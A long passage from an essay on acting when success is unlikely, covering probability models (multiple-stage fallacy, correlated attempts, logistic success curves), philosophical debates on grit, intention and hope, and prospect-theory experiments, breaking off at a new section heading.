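Suppose there is a 25% chance that the device's makers are an excellent team, in which case each condition has a 90% chance of holding. Otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each condition still has a 30% chance on its own, but the chance that all four hold is now 16.4%, about twenty times the earlier figure. A team that finds funding is probably a good one, so its design is also more likely to work. The chance of each condition, given that the ones before it hold, is therefore 30%, 70%, 87% and 90%, and these are the figures to multiply.

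The shared cause also changes which preparation is worthwhile. If a donor guarantees the funding, the chance of success more than triples in the independent case, from 0.8% to 2.7%, but rises only from 16.4% to 18.3% with the shared cause, because the teams that could meet the other conditions would mostly have found funding anyway. Raising the chance of an excellent team from 25% to 50% helps more, doubling the chance of success to 33%.

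Substitutes also weaken the model. If the makers could reach hospitals through a second channel with an independent 30% chance, the chance of meeting the adoption condition rises from 30% to 51%, and the project can still succeed if the first channel fails. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links*, a paper on economic development, notes that the effects of such complementary conditions are often smaller than expected, partly because people find substitutes.

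### The multiple-stage fallacy and the neglect of shared causes

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. As the wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to 1.6% (0.5⁶). By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

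Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy and identifies three errors in it. People multiply the chances that the stages seem to have today, instead of estimating each one on the assumption that every earlier stage has succeeded. They treat stages as necessary that can be bypassed, as Trump bypassed a convention fight by winning enough delegates beforehand. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so listing enough stages can make almost any outcome look improbable. The markets' 75% might have reflected an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the convention after that, and a forecaster trained to fear overconfidence would hesitate to give either number.

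The result is very sensitive to this reluctance, since six stages at 70% each give 12%. In a May 2016 article quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), Silver himself wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate.

Yudkowsky goes too far in advising against the whole method. His other example was an estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. The blogger who made the estimate, jefftk (2016), replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his factors had been conditional from the start and that he knew of no other route likely enough to matter. He conceded that it is hard to imagine having seen the earlier stages succeed. But listing the steps helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating what a plan will take. Businesses also use the method successfully to estimate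 how many visitors to a website will buy something, but they have data on each step, which someone planning an unprecedented project lacks. Such a planner can at least make a separate estimate for the whole project and investigate if the two estimates differ.

People make the opposite mistake when they add up the chances of separate routes to an outcome. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the chance of each of many routes makes the total far too high. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 2% chance, the total is 20%, but someone who gives each 4% gets 40%.

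Ignoring a shared cause produces the same overconfidence even when each estimate is right. In the 2016 general election, according to Quanta Magazine (2016), the polls underestimated Trump's support in key states by two to six percentage points, all in the same direction. Suppose a candidate trails in three states, has a 30% chance in each, and must win all three. If the states are independent, the candidate's chance is 2.7%. If a single polling error would decide all three, it is 30%. The rival, who needs only one of the three, has a 97.3% chance if the states are independent and 70% if they are decided together. Wrongly assuming independence therefore understates the chance that everything will go right for the first candidate and overstates the chance that at least one thing will go right for the rival.

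### When one success among many attempts is enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, 35 attempts give a 51% chance of success and 114 give 90%. Each attempt adds less to the chance of success than the one before, because an earlier attempt may already have succeeded. The first adds two percentage points and the 35th adds one.

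The formula fails if the 2% reflects doubt about whether success is possible at all. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a proposed mechanism is real, in which case it works every time. The first attempt shows whether it is real, so the other 34 add nothing. Now suppose there is a 4% chance that the mechanism is real, in which case each attempt succeeds half the time. The first attempt again has a 2% chance of success, but no number of attempts can raise the total above 4%. After five failures, the chance that the mechanism is real has dropped to about 0.1%, and there is little reason to continue. If the attempts were independent and each had a known 2% chance, the sixth would still have a 2% chance after five failures.

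In *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?* (2021), the economist Andrew Lo describes a typical cancer drug programme as a $200 million investment with a 5% chance of a payoff worth $12.3 billion ten years later. Few investors want to back a single programme. A fund that backed 150 independent programmes would cost $30 billion and have a 99.95% chance of at least one success. It would have a 98.18% chance of at least three, which would bring in $36.9 billion. Because that chance is so high, Lo proposes financing the fund with bonds.

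The calculation depends heavily on the programmes succeeding or failing independently. The chance of at least three successes falls to 89.3% with a 10% correlation between each pair of programmes, 56.1% with a 40% correlation and 22.9% with an 80% correlation. The average number of successes stays at 7.5. Lo reports that an industry executive compared drug companies to young children playing football, who all crowd around the ball. Preparation in this model therefore includes finding attempts that would fail for different reasons.

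A group of unlikely attempts is more likely to produce at least one success if the attempts don't all depend on the same uncertain assumption. *Cancer megafunds with in silico and in vitro validation* models a fund of 150 programmes in which 75 cannot succeed and the other 75 each have a 10% chance, an average of 5%. At least one success is practically certain. If all 150 instead relied on one theory that had a 50% chance of being false, and each had a 10% chance of success if the theory was true, the average would still be 5%, but the fund would have about a 50% chance of producing no successes.

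Researchers often cannot tell whether their approach is bad or the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, works out the best policy for a solver who can pay to think up new approaches, each of which is either valid or flawed. A valid approach produces a breakthrough sooner if the problem is easy. When the solver knows the difficulty, the best policy is to give each approach a fixed amount of effort and then abandon it for good. When the difficulty is unknown, returning to an earlier approach makes sense, because if a second approach also fails, the problem is probably harder than it looked, and the first failure is weaker evidence that the first approach was flawed. In one of Wu's examples, the solver spends 1.06 units of time on the first approach and the same on the second, then divides effort between them for a while before looking for a third.

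Whether a solver should keep looking for new approaches depends on what "hard" means. Wu proves that if hard problems are merely slow to solve, the solver should never stop looking, because long failure on the existing approaches eventually shows that they are flawed, and work on a flawed approach gives no information about the problem's difficulty. If hard problems are impossible, the solver should stop after a limited number of approaches. For example, suppose a problem has an even chance of being solvable, and each approach has a 75% chance of being valid if it is. Exhausting one approach without success lowers the chance that the problem is solvable to 20%, exhausting two lowers it to 6%, and exhausting three lowers it to 1.5%.

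### An opening that may never come

Some successes depend on an opening the planner does not control, such as a change of government or sudden public interest in a disease. If o is the chance of an opening, r the chance of being ready when it comes, and s the chance of success for someone who is ready, the overall chance of success is o × r × s. If o is 20%, r is 10% and s is 50%, the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1%. Raising r to 50% raises the overall chance to 5%.

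The preparation will probably look wasted, because in 80 cases out of 100 no opening comes, and in 15 of the other 20 the planner is not ready or fails anyway. But if success is worth 1,000 units, the extra four percentage points are worth 40, and the preparation is worthwhile if it takes less than that. Work that makes an opening more likely and work that improves readiness also reinforce each other. Doubling the chance of an opening adds one point to the total when readiness is 10% and five points when it is 50%.

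This is the formal case for cultivating enabling conditions, and it is strongest for conditions that serve many purposes. Suppose the 20% consists of four mutually exclusive openings, each with a 5% chance. Specialised preparation that raises readiness from 10% to 50% for one opening brings the total chance of success to 2%. General preparation that raises readiness to only 30%, but for all four, brings it to 3%. Savings, skills and good working relationships are often useful across many openings, while a detailed plan for one scenario usually is not.

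The model assumes that readiness lasts until it is needed. If the 20% chance of an opening is spread evenly over ten years, about 4% of it falls in the first two. A planner whose readiness reaches 50% but drops back to 10% after two years has a total chance of just under 2%, less than half of the 5% that the formula gives, so planning has to account for the resources needed to stay ready. The 50% chance of success must also be conditional on the opening occurring. A crisis that makes a government willing to fund a vaccine, for example, may also leave little time to make one.

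### The logistic success curve

The fourth model summarises progress without describing its parts. It assumes that each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by a constant, and so adds a fixed amount to the log odds. If x is the natural logarithm of the odds, the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

which traces an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Differentiating gives a slope of e⁻ˣ / (1 + e⁻ˣ)². Since 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is p and e⁻ˣ / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is 1 − p, the slope is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%, so a small increase in log odds adds roughly 25 times as much probability in the middle as near the bottom. For a full doubling of the odds, the ratio is about 17.

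Yudkowsky applied the curve to hopeless projects in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Amber, an investor, asks Coral, a computer security expert, to help a company whose trading drones will handle money but whose head does not take security seriously. Amber hopes to raise the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10%. Coral replies that the odds against success are more like 1,000,000 to 1, and that tactful advice might quintuple the chance, cutting the odds against to 200,000 to 1. In percentages, that is a move "from 0.0% to 0.0%". Reaching 10% would take nearly seventeen doublings of the odds of success. By contrast, a project that starts at 15% could be worth pushing to 30% or 80%, and quintupling its odds would bring it to 47%.

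When success is unlikely, the curve resembles a product of conditions, because doubling the odds almost doubles the probability and each improvement adds more probability than the one before. When success is likely, it resembles repeated attempts, because each doubling of the odds roughly halves the remaining chance of failure.

The dialogue offers no data for the curve, and effort does not always multiply the odds by a constant. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* instead models a problem as unsolved until people have spent a threshold amount of resources, and completely solved after that. In *Areas of endeavour*, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows the threshold, expected benefits should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. If the threshold lies between 1 and 1,000 person-years and is equally likely to fall within each doubling in that range,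 each doubling of effort adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success. Going from one person-year to two then adds as much as going from 100 to 200. In this model early work is the most productive, the reverse of what the logistic curve implies for a project whose chance of success starts near zero.

The value of preparation also depends on how certain the starting estimate is. Suppose Coral is 95% confident in her million-to-one estimate but thinks there is a 5% probability that the company's chance of success is 15%. Quintupling the odds then raises the average chance of success by about 1.6 percentage points, nearly all of it from the possibility that her estimate is wrong. That could justify the effort, provided she keeps the weight at 5% and the advice would work equally well in both cases.

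### Whether to maximise log odds

Raising the log odds of a single goal always raises its probability, so two people ranking improvements whose effects are certain will agree whether they use log odds or probability. Log odds show progress at low probabilities more clearly than percentages do. A team that improves its odds from one in a million to one in a thousand has gained about ten bits, half the distance to an even chance, but only about 0.1 percentage points. Yudkowsky later used bits of log odds as the unit for his "dignity points".

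The measure fails when someone chooses between goals. Suppose two projects have equally valuable results, but one has a 1% chance of success and the other has a 50% chance. A month's work would add two bits to the first or one bit to the second. Counting bits favours the first project, but its chance of success would rise by only about three percentage points, compared with about seventeen for the second.

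Maximising log odds can also fail for a single goal when the result of an action is uncertain. Suppose a planner can keep a 10% chance of success or try a new strategy that is equally likely to leave a chance of 50% or 0.1%. The new strategy gives about a 25% chance overall, but its average log odds are about −5 bits, compared with −3.2 for the safe option. A planner who maximised average log odds would therefore keep the 10% chance. The planner would also refuse any strategy with any risk of making success impossible, because the log odds of a zero chance are minus infinity.

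Comparing uses of effort therefore requires the change in probability rather than in log odds. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* likewise compares problems by the impact of one more unit of resources. The change in probability should include what the work allows others to do later. If the team that gained ten bits stops at one in a thousand and nobody follows, it has added a tenth of a percentage point. But suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody else later adds another ten bits. Those would bring the chance of success to about 50% with the team's work in place, but only to one in a thousand without it. The team's work then adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success, almost all of which depends on the successor.

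## Philosophical arguments about trying when failure is likely

A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success progresses only if people keep working on it while expecting it to fail. Expected value can justify that work, but it does not explain how someone can be committed to a goal they expect to miss. Trying, intending, committing and hoping differ in what a person must believe, and philosophers disagree about how strong those requirements are.

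### Trying, intending and believing in success

Trying requires very little confidence in success, since someone can try to open a jammed door while expecting it to stay shut. Intending seems to require more, because people build further plans on what they intend. A traveller who intends to fly to Chicago tonight turns down dinner in New York and asks a friend to meet her at the airport, which would make little sense if she thought she would never arrive. The philosopher J. David Velleman concludes that forming a plan means settling what will happen, so a person who doubts the result has only a goal.

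In a well-known counterexample from Donald Davidson, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies. He doubts that the tenth will be legible, but if it is, he made it legible intentionally.

Perhaps the man intends only to try, which fits his beliefs because he is sure that he will press hard. But "trying" can mean almost anything, and an applicant who posts one form has in some sense tried to become a lawyer. The philosopher Sarah Paul adds that a serious goal rules out other pursuits. Someone committed to a legal career can't also work her way into a crime syndicate and wait to see which succeeds, even if she could still sit every law exam. She must be committed to the career itself, although she may doubt that she will have one.

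Richard Holton's solution, in *Partial belief, partial intention* (2008), allows both belief and intention to be partial. A person partially believes that they will succeed if they treat both success and failure as live possibilities. They partially intend an action if it is one of several that they plan for the same end. For example, a man with overdue library books may plan to return them on his way home and also plan to renew them online. He knows he will need only one of these plans, but it is sensible to pack both the books and his laptop. Critics reply that he could have an ordinary intention with conditions attached, such as to return the books if he has time and renew them if he doesn't.

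Partial intention suits someone with several routes to a goal, but it is less help to someone with only one, who may fully intend to take it while doubting that it will work. Holton's weaker demand on belief matters most for that person. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton holds that intending requires at most a partial belief in success. Someone with a 1% chance can meet that requirement if they take the chance seriously enough to plan around it.

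### Grit and the evidential threshold

Setbacks make commitment harder because each one can lower a person's expectation of success. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) ask whether someone can rationally persevere through them. They point out that many people quit without giving in to any temptation. A graduate student who leaves academia after a series of rejections may want the career as much as ever but no longer believe that more effort will get her there. Grit therefore depends partly on how a person responds to evidence, and not only on willpower.

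Rejections are real evidence about a writer's chances of success. Most successful novelists were rejected many times before anyone recognised their work, but so were far more writers who never succeeded. Refusing to think about the rejections would protect a writer's confidence, but it would also stop her from improving her work or noticing when she should quit. She could instead believe that she will fail and act as though she will succeed. Morton and Paul compare this to climbing a ladder that one believes is unsound. Doing so is not sensible, although treating a sound ladder as unsafe is a sensible precaution.

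Their own answer relies on the evidential threshold, which is how much evidence a person requires before changing a belief. Committing to a goal raises the threshold for deciding that it is out of reach. Suppose a student could happily study English, physics or political science. One disastrous English paper may be enough for her to rule out English. But if she chooses physics, she should require much more than one bad exam before concluding that she cannot succeed at it.

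Morton and Paul defend this change in two steps. First, a policy for handling evidence must be a good way of reaching the truth. Evidence about a distant goal with a flexible deadline is usually inconclusive, so they think several policies meet this standard. Second, practical considerations can favour one of those policies over the others. The ability to persevere is valuable because without it people could complete difficult projects only if they happened to meet few obstacles. This gives a person reason to use a policy that protects her from giving up too early. She does not treat the usefulness of believing she will succeed as evidence that she will.

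The first step is the more controversial. Some philosophers hold that a body of evidence always supports exactly one rational attitude. If so, we could never use practical considerations to choose between rational attitudes, because there would be only one. Following William James, Paul and Morton reply in *Believing in Others* that caring about truth does not determine how cautious or adventurous to be in forming beliefs.

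Even if they are right, the protection is limited. The committed person still keeps track of her setbacks and uses each one to change how she works. If enough accumulate, she should lower her expectations sharply. A commitment also cannot cancel evidence she had before making it. An adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes, and never managed it, cannot make it reasonable to expect a career as a world-class runner by resolving to have one.

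A high threshold also slows a person's response to good news. Morton and Paul think this does little harm, since someone who misses a small rise in confidence will at worst work harder than necessary.

The account works most naturally for beliefs that a person either holds or drops. Morton and Paul intend it to cover credences too, but do not work out how. Someone who updates a credence by conditional probability changes it with every relevant piece of evidence, so she has no threshold to raise. She can still disagree with an observer about how much evidence a setback provides. Suppose a novelist and her friend both start by giving her a 30% chance of success. The friend thinks each rejection is twice as likely if she will fail as if she will succeed, while the novelist thinks it is only 1.2 times as likely. If they treat the rejections as independent evidence, then after five of them the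 friend's estimate is 1.3% and the novelist's is 14.7%. Both ratios may be defensible when little is known about how often successful writers are rejected. Better data would narrow the range of defensible ratios, and so limit how far a gritty person's estimate could reasonably differ from an observer's.

### Why scarcity changes the verdict

Morton and Paul do not recommend a high threshold to everyone. People who live in severe poverty or face serious discrimination often have less predictable circumstances, so their first estimate of success may be less reliable. Failure can also harm them more. A low-income student who stays in a difficult class and fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college, while a richer student can recover.

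They also cite an anecdote from the psychologist Claude Steele about organic chemistry at Princeton, a course that aspiring doctors must do well in. Advisers suggested that struggling students drop the course and take it later or elsewhere. Most white and Asian students readily agreed. Black students more often stayed past the deadline for dropping it, and often received low grades that damaged their chances of entering medical school. Similarly, health research has found that people who work hard towards their goals while facing financial insecurity and discrimination tend to be less healthy than equally determined people with more advantages.

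Morton and Paul conclude that the same display of grit might be rational for a privileged person and irrational for a poor one, and that quitting can reflect good reasoning. They therefore doubt the value of teaching grit to disadvantaged students, since much of the research showing its benefits studied people from better-off families. They acknowledge that the question needs more evidence.

Severe consequences of failure may justify a different decision without changing the estimated chance of success. Suppose two students each have a 60% chance of passing a course, and passing is worth 10 units to both. Failing is worth −5 units to the richer student and −50 to the poorer one. Staying is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = +4 units to the first and 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14 to the second. The poorer student should drop the course even though he is as confident of passing as the richer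 one. Unpredictable circumstances are a better reason for a lower threshold, because they affect how well the evidence supports the original estimate.

In *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?*, Radoilska (2023) rejects the conclusion about scarcity. She discusses people with addictions, whose past failures make success look unlikely even when they have money and support. She argues that advising them to stay alert to signs of failure removes their protection against despair when they most need it. In her view, they already treat every relapse as conclusive evidence of failure and underestimate how much harder their task is than ordinary self-control.

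Radoilska's evidence is three fictional cases based on a psychiatrist's experience, and at least one can support the opposite conclusion. A chief executive stops taking his medication a month before he retires, against medical advice, so that he can enjoy his farewell party. He is convinced that alcohol will cause him no problems in retirement. He drinks at the party and returns to heavy drinking. Radoilska attributes his relapse to how he reacted to the disappointments of retirement, but he could also have benefited from a lower threshold for accepting bad news before the party. Her objection is more persuasive for goals that have no good alternative. A student can drop organic chemistry and take it later, but someone with a dangerous addiction cannot switch to an easier goal than recovery.

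### Whether success is up to the person

Before *Grit*, Berislav Marušić had defended the bolder view that people who sincerely resolve to do something that is up to them should believe they will do it, even if most people who make the same resolution fail. He argued that they should use evidence of difficulty to decide whether and how to act, but not to predict what they will do. A person who resolves to run a marathon can therefore take the dropout rate as a reason to train early, without concluding that she may drop out.

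Morton and Paul reply that people rarely know whether achieving a difficult goal is up to them. A new doctoral student may have talent and funding, but she has never attempted anything so demanding. She can sincerely commit to finishing while unsure whether her best effort will be enough.

Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, argues that their account neglects freedom. He compares a graduate student who keeps submitting a paper to leading journals with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine for the jackpot. Both are committed, and their chances of success may be similar. But only the student's efforts help determine the result, so she may be right to see her prospects differently from an impartial observer, while the gambler is not.

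Marušić also finds two problems with the evidential threshold. First, a commitment cannot change the meaning of evidence a person has already considered, so grit applies only to evidence she has not considered. Someone who thinks carefully about the risks in advance therefore has less room for grit than someone who starts without thinking. Second, an observer may ask a committed person why she expects to succeed where others failed. The true answer is that her commitment justifies a higher threshold, but she cannot offer it as a reason for her belief because a commitment is not evidence of success.

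On Marušić's view, the student should treat her future as a practical question to the extent that it is up to her. She considers what to do next and responds creatively to each rejection, so her persistence is more than repetition. A person who has lost her grit asks only what her chances are. The view gives less guidance about the part of the result she cannot control. The student can decide to revise her paper, but she has to predict whether the editors will accept it, and that prediction matters when she considers spending another five years on similar papers.

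### Hope and attitudes to risk

Two people can have the same evidence, confidence and desires, and still differ over whether to keep trying. Rioux (2022), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, describes two aspiring novelists, Gabriel and Jules, who have each collected six rejections. Both badly want to succeed and know they probably won't. Jules looks for other work, while Gabriel revises his manuscript and sends it out again. Rioux attributes Gabriel's persistence to a kind of hope that directs his attention to how good success would be and away from how unlikely it is, so that he gives more weight to the possibility that things will go very well.

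Rioux argues that both choices can be rational, using a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that extends expected utility to include attitudes to risk. In this theory, an option's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. For example, persevering might have a 50% chance of leaving a novelist very poor, worth 0, a 25% chance of leaving him poor, worth 20, and a 25% chance of success, worth 100. If r(p) is the weight he gives to a probability p, persevering is worth 0 + r(0.5) × 20 + r(0.25) × 80.

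| Attitude to risk | Weight given to p | Weight of a 25% chance | Value of persevering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoidant | p² | 6.25% | 10 |
| Neutral | p | 25% | 30 |
| Inclined | √p | 50% | 54 |

Suppose another job is worth 35 for certain. Jules should take it if he is risk-neutral or risk-averse, and Gabriel should keep writing if he is inclined to take risks. They can make these choices even if they agree about the odds.

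Rioux acknowledges that hope cannot justify every long shot. With the weights in the last row, a 1% chance counts as 10%, so a 1% chance of a success worth 100, with nothing otherwise, is worth 10, well below the value of the job. She also thinks a person's attitude to risk is unreasonable if it undermines their other projects.

Another difficulty is that people's attention shifts. A writer might commit to a book on Monday while thinking about the prize, then abandon it on Tuesday while thinking about the odds, without having learned anything in between. Buchak's original theory avoids some of this instability by giving each person one attitude to risk for all decisions. Rioux wants to relax that rule because people may be bold about their careers and cautious about their health. She would then need to explain why attitudes may vary between kinds of decision but not from day to day.

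### Backup plans

Paul has also argued, in work of her own, that even people who should persevere against long odds should be agnostic, believing neither that they will succeed nor that they will fail. If they fully believed they would succeed, they would see an expensive fallback as a waste of money. That belief would hurt people with few resources most, because they most need a fallback.

A person can be strongly committed to a goal while agnostic about whether she will reach it. An activist may devote her life to ending racial discrimination while thinking that success is extremely unlikely. The strength of her commitment shows in how much she gives up for the goal and how far she arranges her other plans around it. By contrast, a teenager who idly throws a stone at a balloon may expect to hit it without caring enough to throw another.

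Velleman objects that someone who doubts her plans could make several incompatible ones. The traveller who may not reach Chicago, for example, could also plan to have dinner in New York. Paul answers that the two plans have different forms. The main plan is simply to reach Chicago, while the backup is to have dinner in New York if she doesn't. She has to work towards the success of the main plan, but the backup only requires her to keep open a good option that she hopes never to use.

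The traveller also has to consider the two plans separately. If she combined them into one plan, she could complete all of it only by reaching Chicago, and she would have no reason to spend anything on New York. Yet people can reasonably invest in a backup, even if this makes the main plan somewhat less likely to succeed.

How much of the chance of success is worth giving up for a fallback depends on the values at stake. Suppose a cellist has a 20% chance of winning an orchestra post worth 100 units, and gets nothing if she fails. Studying for a teaching diploma would give her a fallback worth 10 units but reduce her practice time. Without the diploma, her expected value is 20. With it, her expected value is 100p + 10(1 − p), where p is her new chance of winning the post. The diploma is worthwhile if p is above about 11%. If the post were worth 2,000 units and she had a 1% chance of winning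 it, the diploma would be worthwhile if she kept more than about half of that chance.

A backup career protects the cellist if it limits the damage from failure and lets her put most of her effort into the audition. It weakens her commitment if it takes so much time that she can no longer realistically win, or if she starts treating the two careers as equals and waits to see which works out. Treating them as equals may be sensible if she has learned that her chances are worse than she thought, but it means giving up her original commitment.

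### William James's climber

In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, William James gave the best-known example of how confidence can help someone succeed. A climber in the Alps can escape only by making a terrible leap, and he has no evidence that he can make it because he has never tried one like it. He jumps well if he is confident, but if he doubts himself he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling, then jumps in despair and falls. James concludes that the climber would be wise to believe what he wants to be true.

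The example contains two claims. The first is that believing in success can make it more likely, a causal claim that experiments can test. The second is that this effect justifies believing more than the evidence supports, which can be false even if the first claim is true.

Suppose the climber has a 30% chance of clearing the gap if he has no confidence and a 60% chance if he is certain of success, with the chance rising evenly in between. More confidence always improves his chance, but certainty would be inaccurate, because he would fall 40% of the time. The only credence that matches the chance it produces is about 43%, since 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.43 ≈ 0.43. He should therefore be certain if he cares only about surviving the leap, and about 43% confident if he cares only about accuracy.

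The two aims agree only if the effect is much stronger. If confident climbers always succeeded and climbers with doubts always fell, a climber who knew this could believe that he would succeed and be right. Morton and Paul accept that such a belief may be justified because holding it makes it true. They doubt that this explains many cases of grit, since believing that you will finish a doctorate or a novel is rarely enough to make it happen.

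The climber also has no other choice, so the example hides the main danger of overconfidence. Suppose he could wait for rescuers with a 75% chance of survival, while jumping gave him a 60% chance. If he were certain that he could make the leap, he might jump anyway. Confidence helps him once he has decided to jump, but it can mislead him while he is deciding. He would do best to judge the leap calmly and then concentrate on his footing, if he can manage both.

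In a 2022 paper in *Episteme*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus separates two arguments in James's work. One relies on belief influencing the result, so it applies only to cases like the climber's. The other relies on the risk of error. Someone who waits for conclusive evidence avoids false beliefs but misses true ones, and evidence alone does not determine how to balance those two risks. This second argument applies to any belief, including beliefs about events nobody can influence. It is also the one that supports the evidential threshold, which would be useful even if confidence had no direct effect on performance.

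### What makes hope rational

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether hope is a help or a weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato describes hope as gullible in one dialogue but suggests in another that it can be rational. On the standard modern account, to hope for an outcome is to want it and believe it is possible. Hope is then easy to justify, because even an outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance is possible.

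The standard account does not easily distinguish hope from despair. In the philosopher Adrienne Martin's example, two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, join an early trial of a drug with about a 1% chance of curing them. Both want to live and understand the odds. Bess hopes to be in the 1%, and this keeps her going. Alan puts more of his energy into preparing for death. On the standard account, both of them hope, and so does someone who wants the cure just as much but has given way to despair.

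Martin answers that Bess treats her desire as a good enough reason to plan for a cure and to imagine life after it. Such fantasies can strengthen her motivation by revealing new reasons to want the outcome. Rioux objects that they can also reveal reasons not to want it, and that two people whose desires are already as strong as they could be may still differ in hope. The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun thinks that hopeful people have a background sense of a future that contains success, which keeps their present effort from feeling wasted.

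These accounts describe what Bess has that a despairing patient lacks, but they do not imply that Alan is making a mistake. Moellendorf's *Hope and Reasons* distinguishes attitudes that reasons permit from those they require, and a 1% chance seems at most to permit hope.

Fritz (2022), in *Hope, Worry, and Suspension of Judgment*, proposes the stricter condition that a person may fittingly hope for something, or worry about it, only if their evidence makes it rational to suspend judgment about whether it will happen. This condition cannot explain the difference between Alan and Bess, who have the same evidence. It is also only a minimum, and *Inquiring about the Future* starts from it and asks what else a person needs to remain rationally hopeful.

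Whether a 1% chance meets Fritz's condition depends on how belief relates to probability. If a 99% probability of failure justifies believing in failure, Bess should believe that the drug won't cure her, and her hope is unfitting. But suppose a hundred patients each have an independent 1% chance of being cured, and each believes that she won't be. Together, their beliefs imply that the drug will cure none of them, though there is a 63% chance that it will cure at least one. This is a reason to think that each patient should suspend judgment about whether she will be cured, even though she is very likely to die.

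Someone who learns that a lump has a 1% chance of being malignant can reasonably worry about it until the test results arrive. If a 99% probability always justified outright belief, that worry would be unfitting, as would worry about most unlikely disasters. Fritz's condition is therefore also more plausible here if statistics alone do not justify outright belief.

On that reading, the source of the 1% matters as well as its size. Bess's figure comes from a general cure rate, and nothing she knows about her own case rules out a cure. Suppose instead that a scan has shown the drug failing, and the remaining 1% is the chance that the hospital mixed up her scan with another patient's. She may then be justified in believing the drug has failed, in which case hoping that it is working no longer fits her evidence. But both 1% chances have the same weight in an expected value calculation, so she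 could still have good reason to pay for a second scan.

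## Experiments on small probabilities, optimism and effort

People rarely give a 1% chance exactly a hundredth of the weight of a certainty. In experiments, they sometimes treat it as several times larger and sometimes as zero, depending largely on how they learned the odds. Other experiments test the claim in James's story of the climber that expecting to succeed makes success more likely.

### When people are told the odds

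Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked students and academics to choose between a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds and 5 pounds for certain. The two options have the same expected value, but 72% preferred the gamble. When the same amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 pounds for certain. The first choice resembles buying a lottery ticket, and the second buying insurance.

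Diminishing utility cannot explain the first choice, because if 5,000 pounds brings less than a thousand times the utility of 5 pounds, people should take the 5 pounds. Kahneman and Tversky proposed instead that people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which can differ from the outcome's probability. In 2020 a team led by Kai Ruggeri put the paper's questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced 94% of the results, though some were weaker.

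Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured the weights more closely. They asked 25 graduate students to compare gambles with a series of sure amounts, to find the amount that each student considered as good as each gamble. They then fitted this formula for the weight given to a probability p:

w(p) = pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c)

If c is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median student had a c of 0.61 for gains. For a 5% chance, pᶜ is then 0.161 and (1 − p)ᶜ is 0.969, so the weight is 0.161 / 1.130^1.64, or about 13%, more than twice the actual probability. Tversky and Kahneman also estimated that the value of a gain grows with its size raised to the power 0.88. With both estimates, a 5% chance of $100 is worth about $10 for certain, twice its expected value. The students' actual answers were higher than $10.

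| Gamble | Expected value | Median sure amount judged equally good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | +$5 | +$14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | +$95 | +$78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 |

The students overvalued the unlikely gain and would have overpaid to avoid the unlikely loss. The last row shows a likely loss with a small chance of escape. The median student would rather face a 95% chance of losing $100 than pay $90 to avoid it, because he or she gives so much weight to the 5% chance of losing nothing. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full pattern, seeking risk when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoiding it when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely.

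The weights also affect how much people value a change in probability. In a 1990 study by the economist Drazen Prelec, most respondents preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. But when he added a 32% chance of $20,000 to both options, most preferred the one with the $30,000 prize. The extra percentage point mattered more when it raised the chance of winning from 1% to 2% than when it raised it from 33% to 34%. People who think this way may put too much effort into doubling a tiny chance and too little into improving a moderate one by several points.

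Applying the formula to very small probabilities is risky. It implies that people treat a 0.1% chance as though it were about 1.4%, but Tversky and Kahneman found a good fit only between 5% and 95%. In their 1979 paper, they suggested that people either ignore extremely unlikely events or overweight them. The students in the later experiment also paid little attention to the size of an unlikely prize, valuing a 1% chance of $200 at $10 and a 1% chance of $400 at only $12. These results cannot show how people would respond to a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous benefit.

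### When people learn the odds from experience

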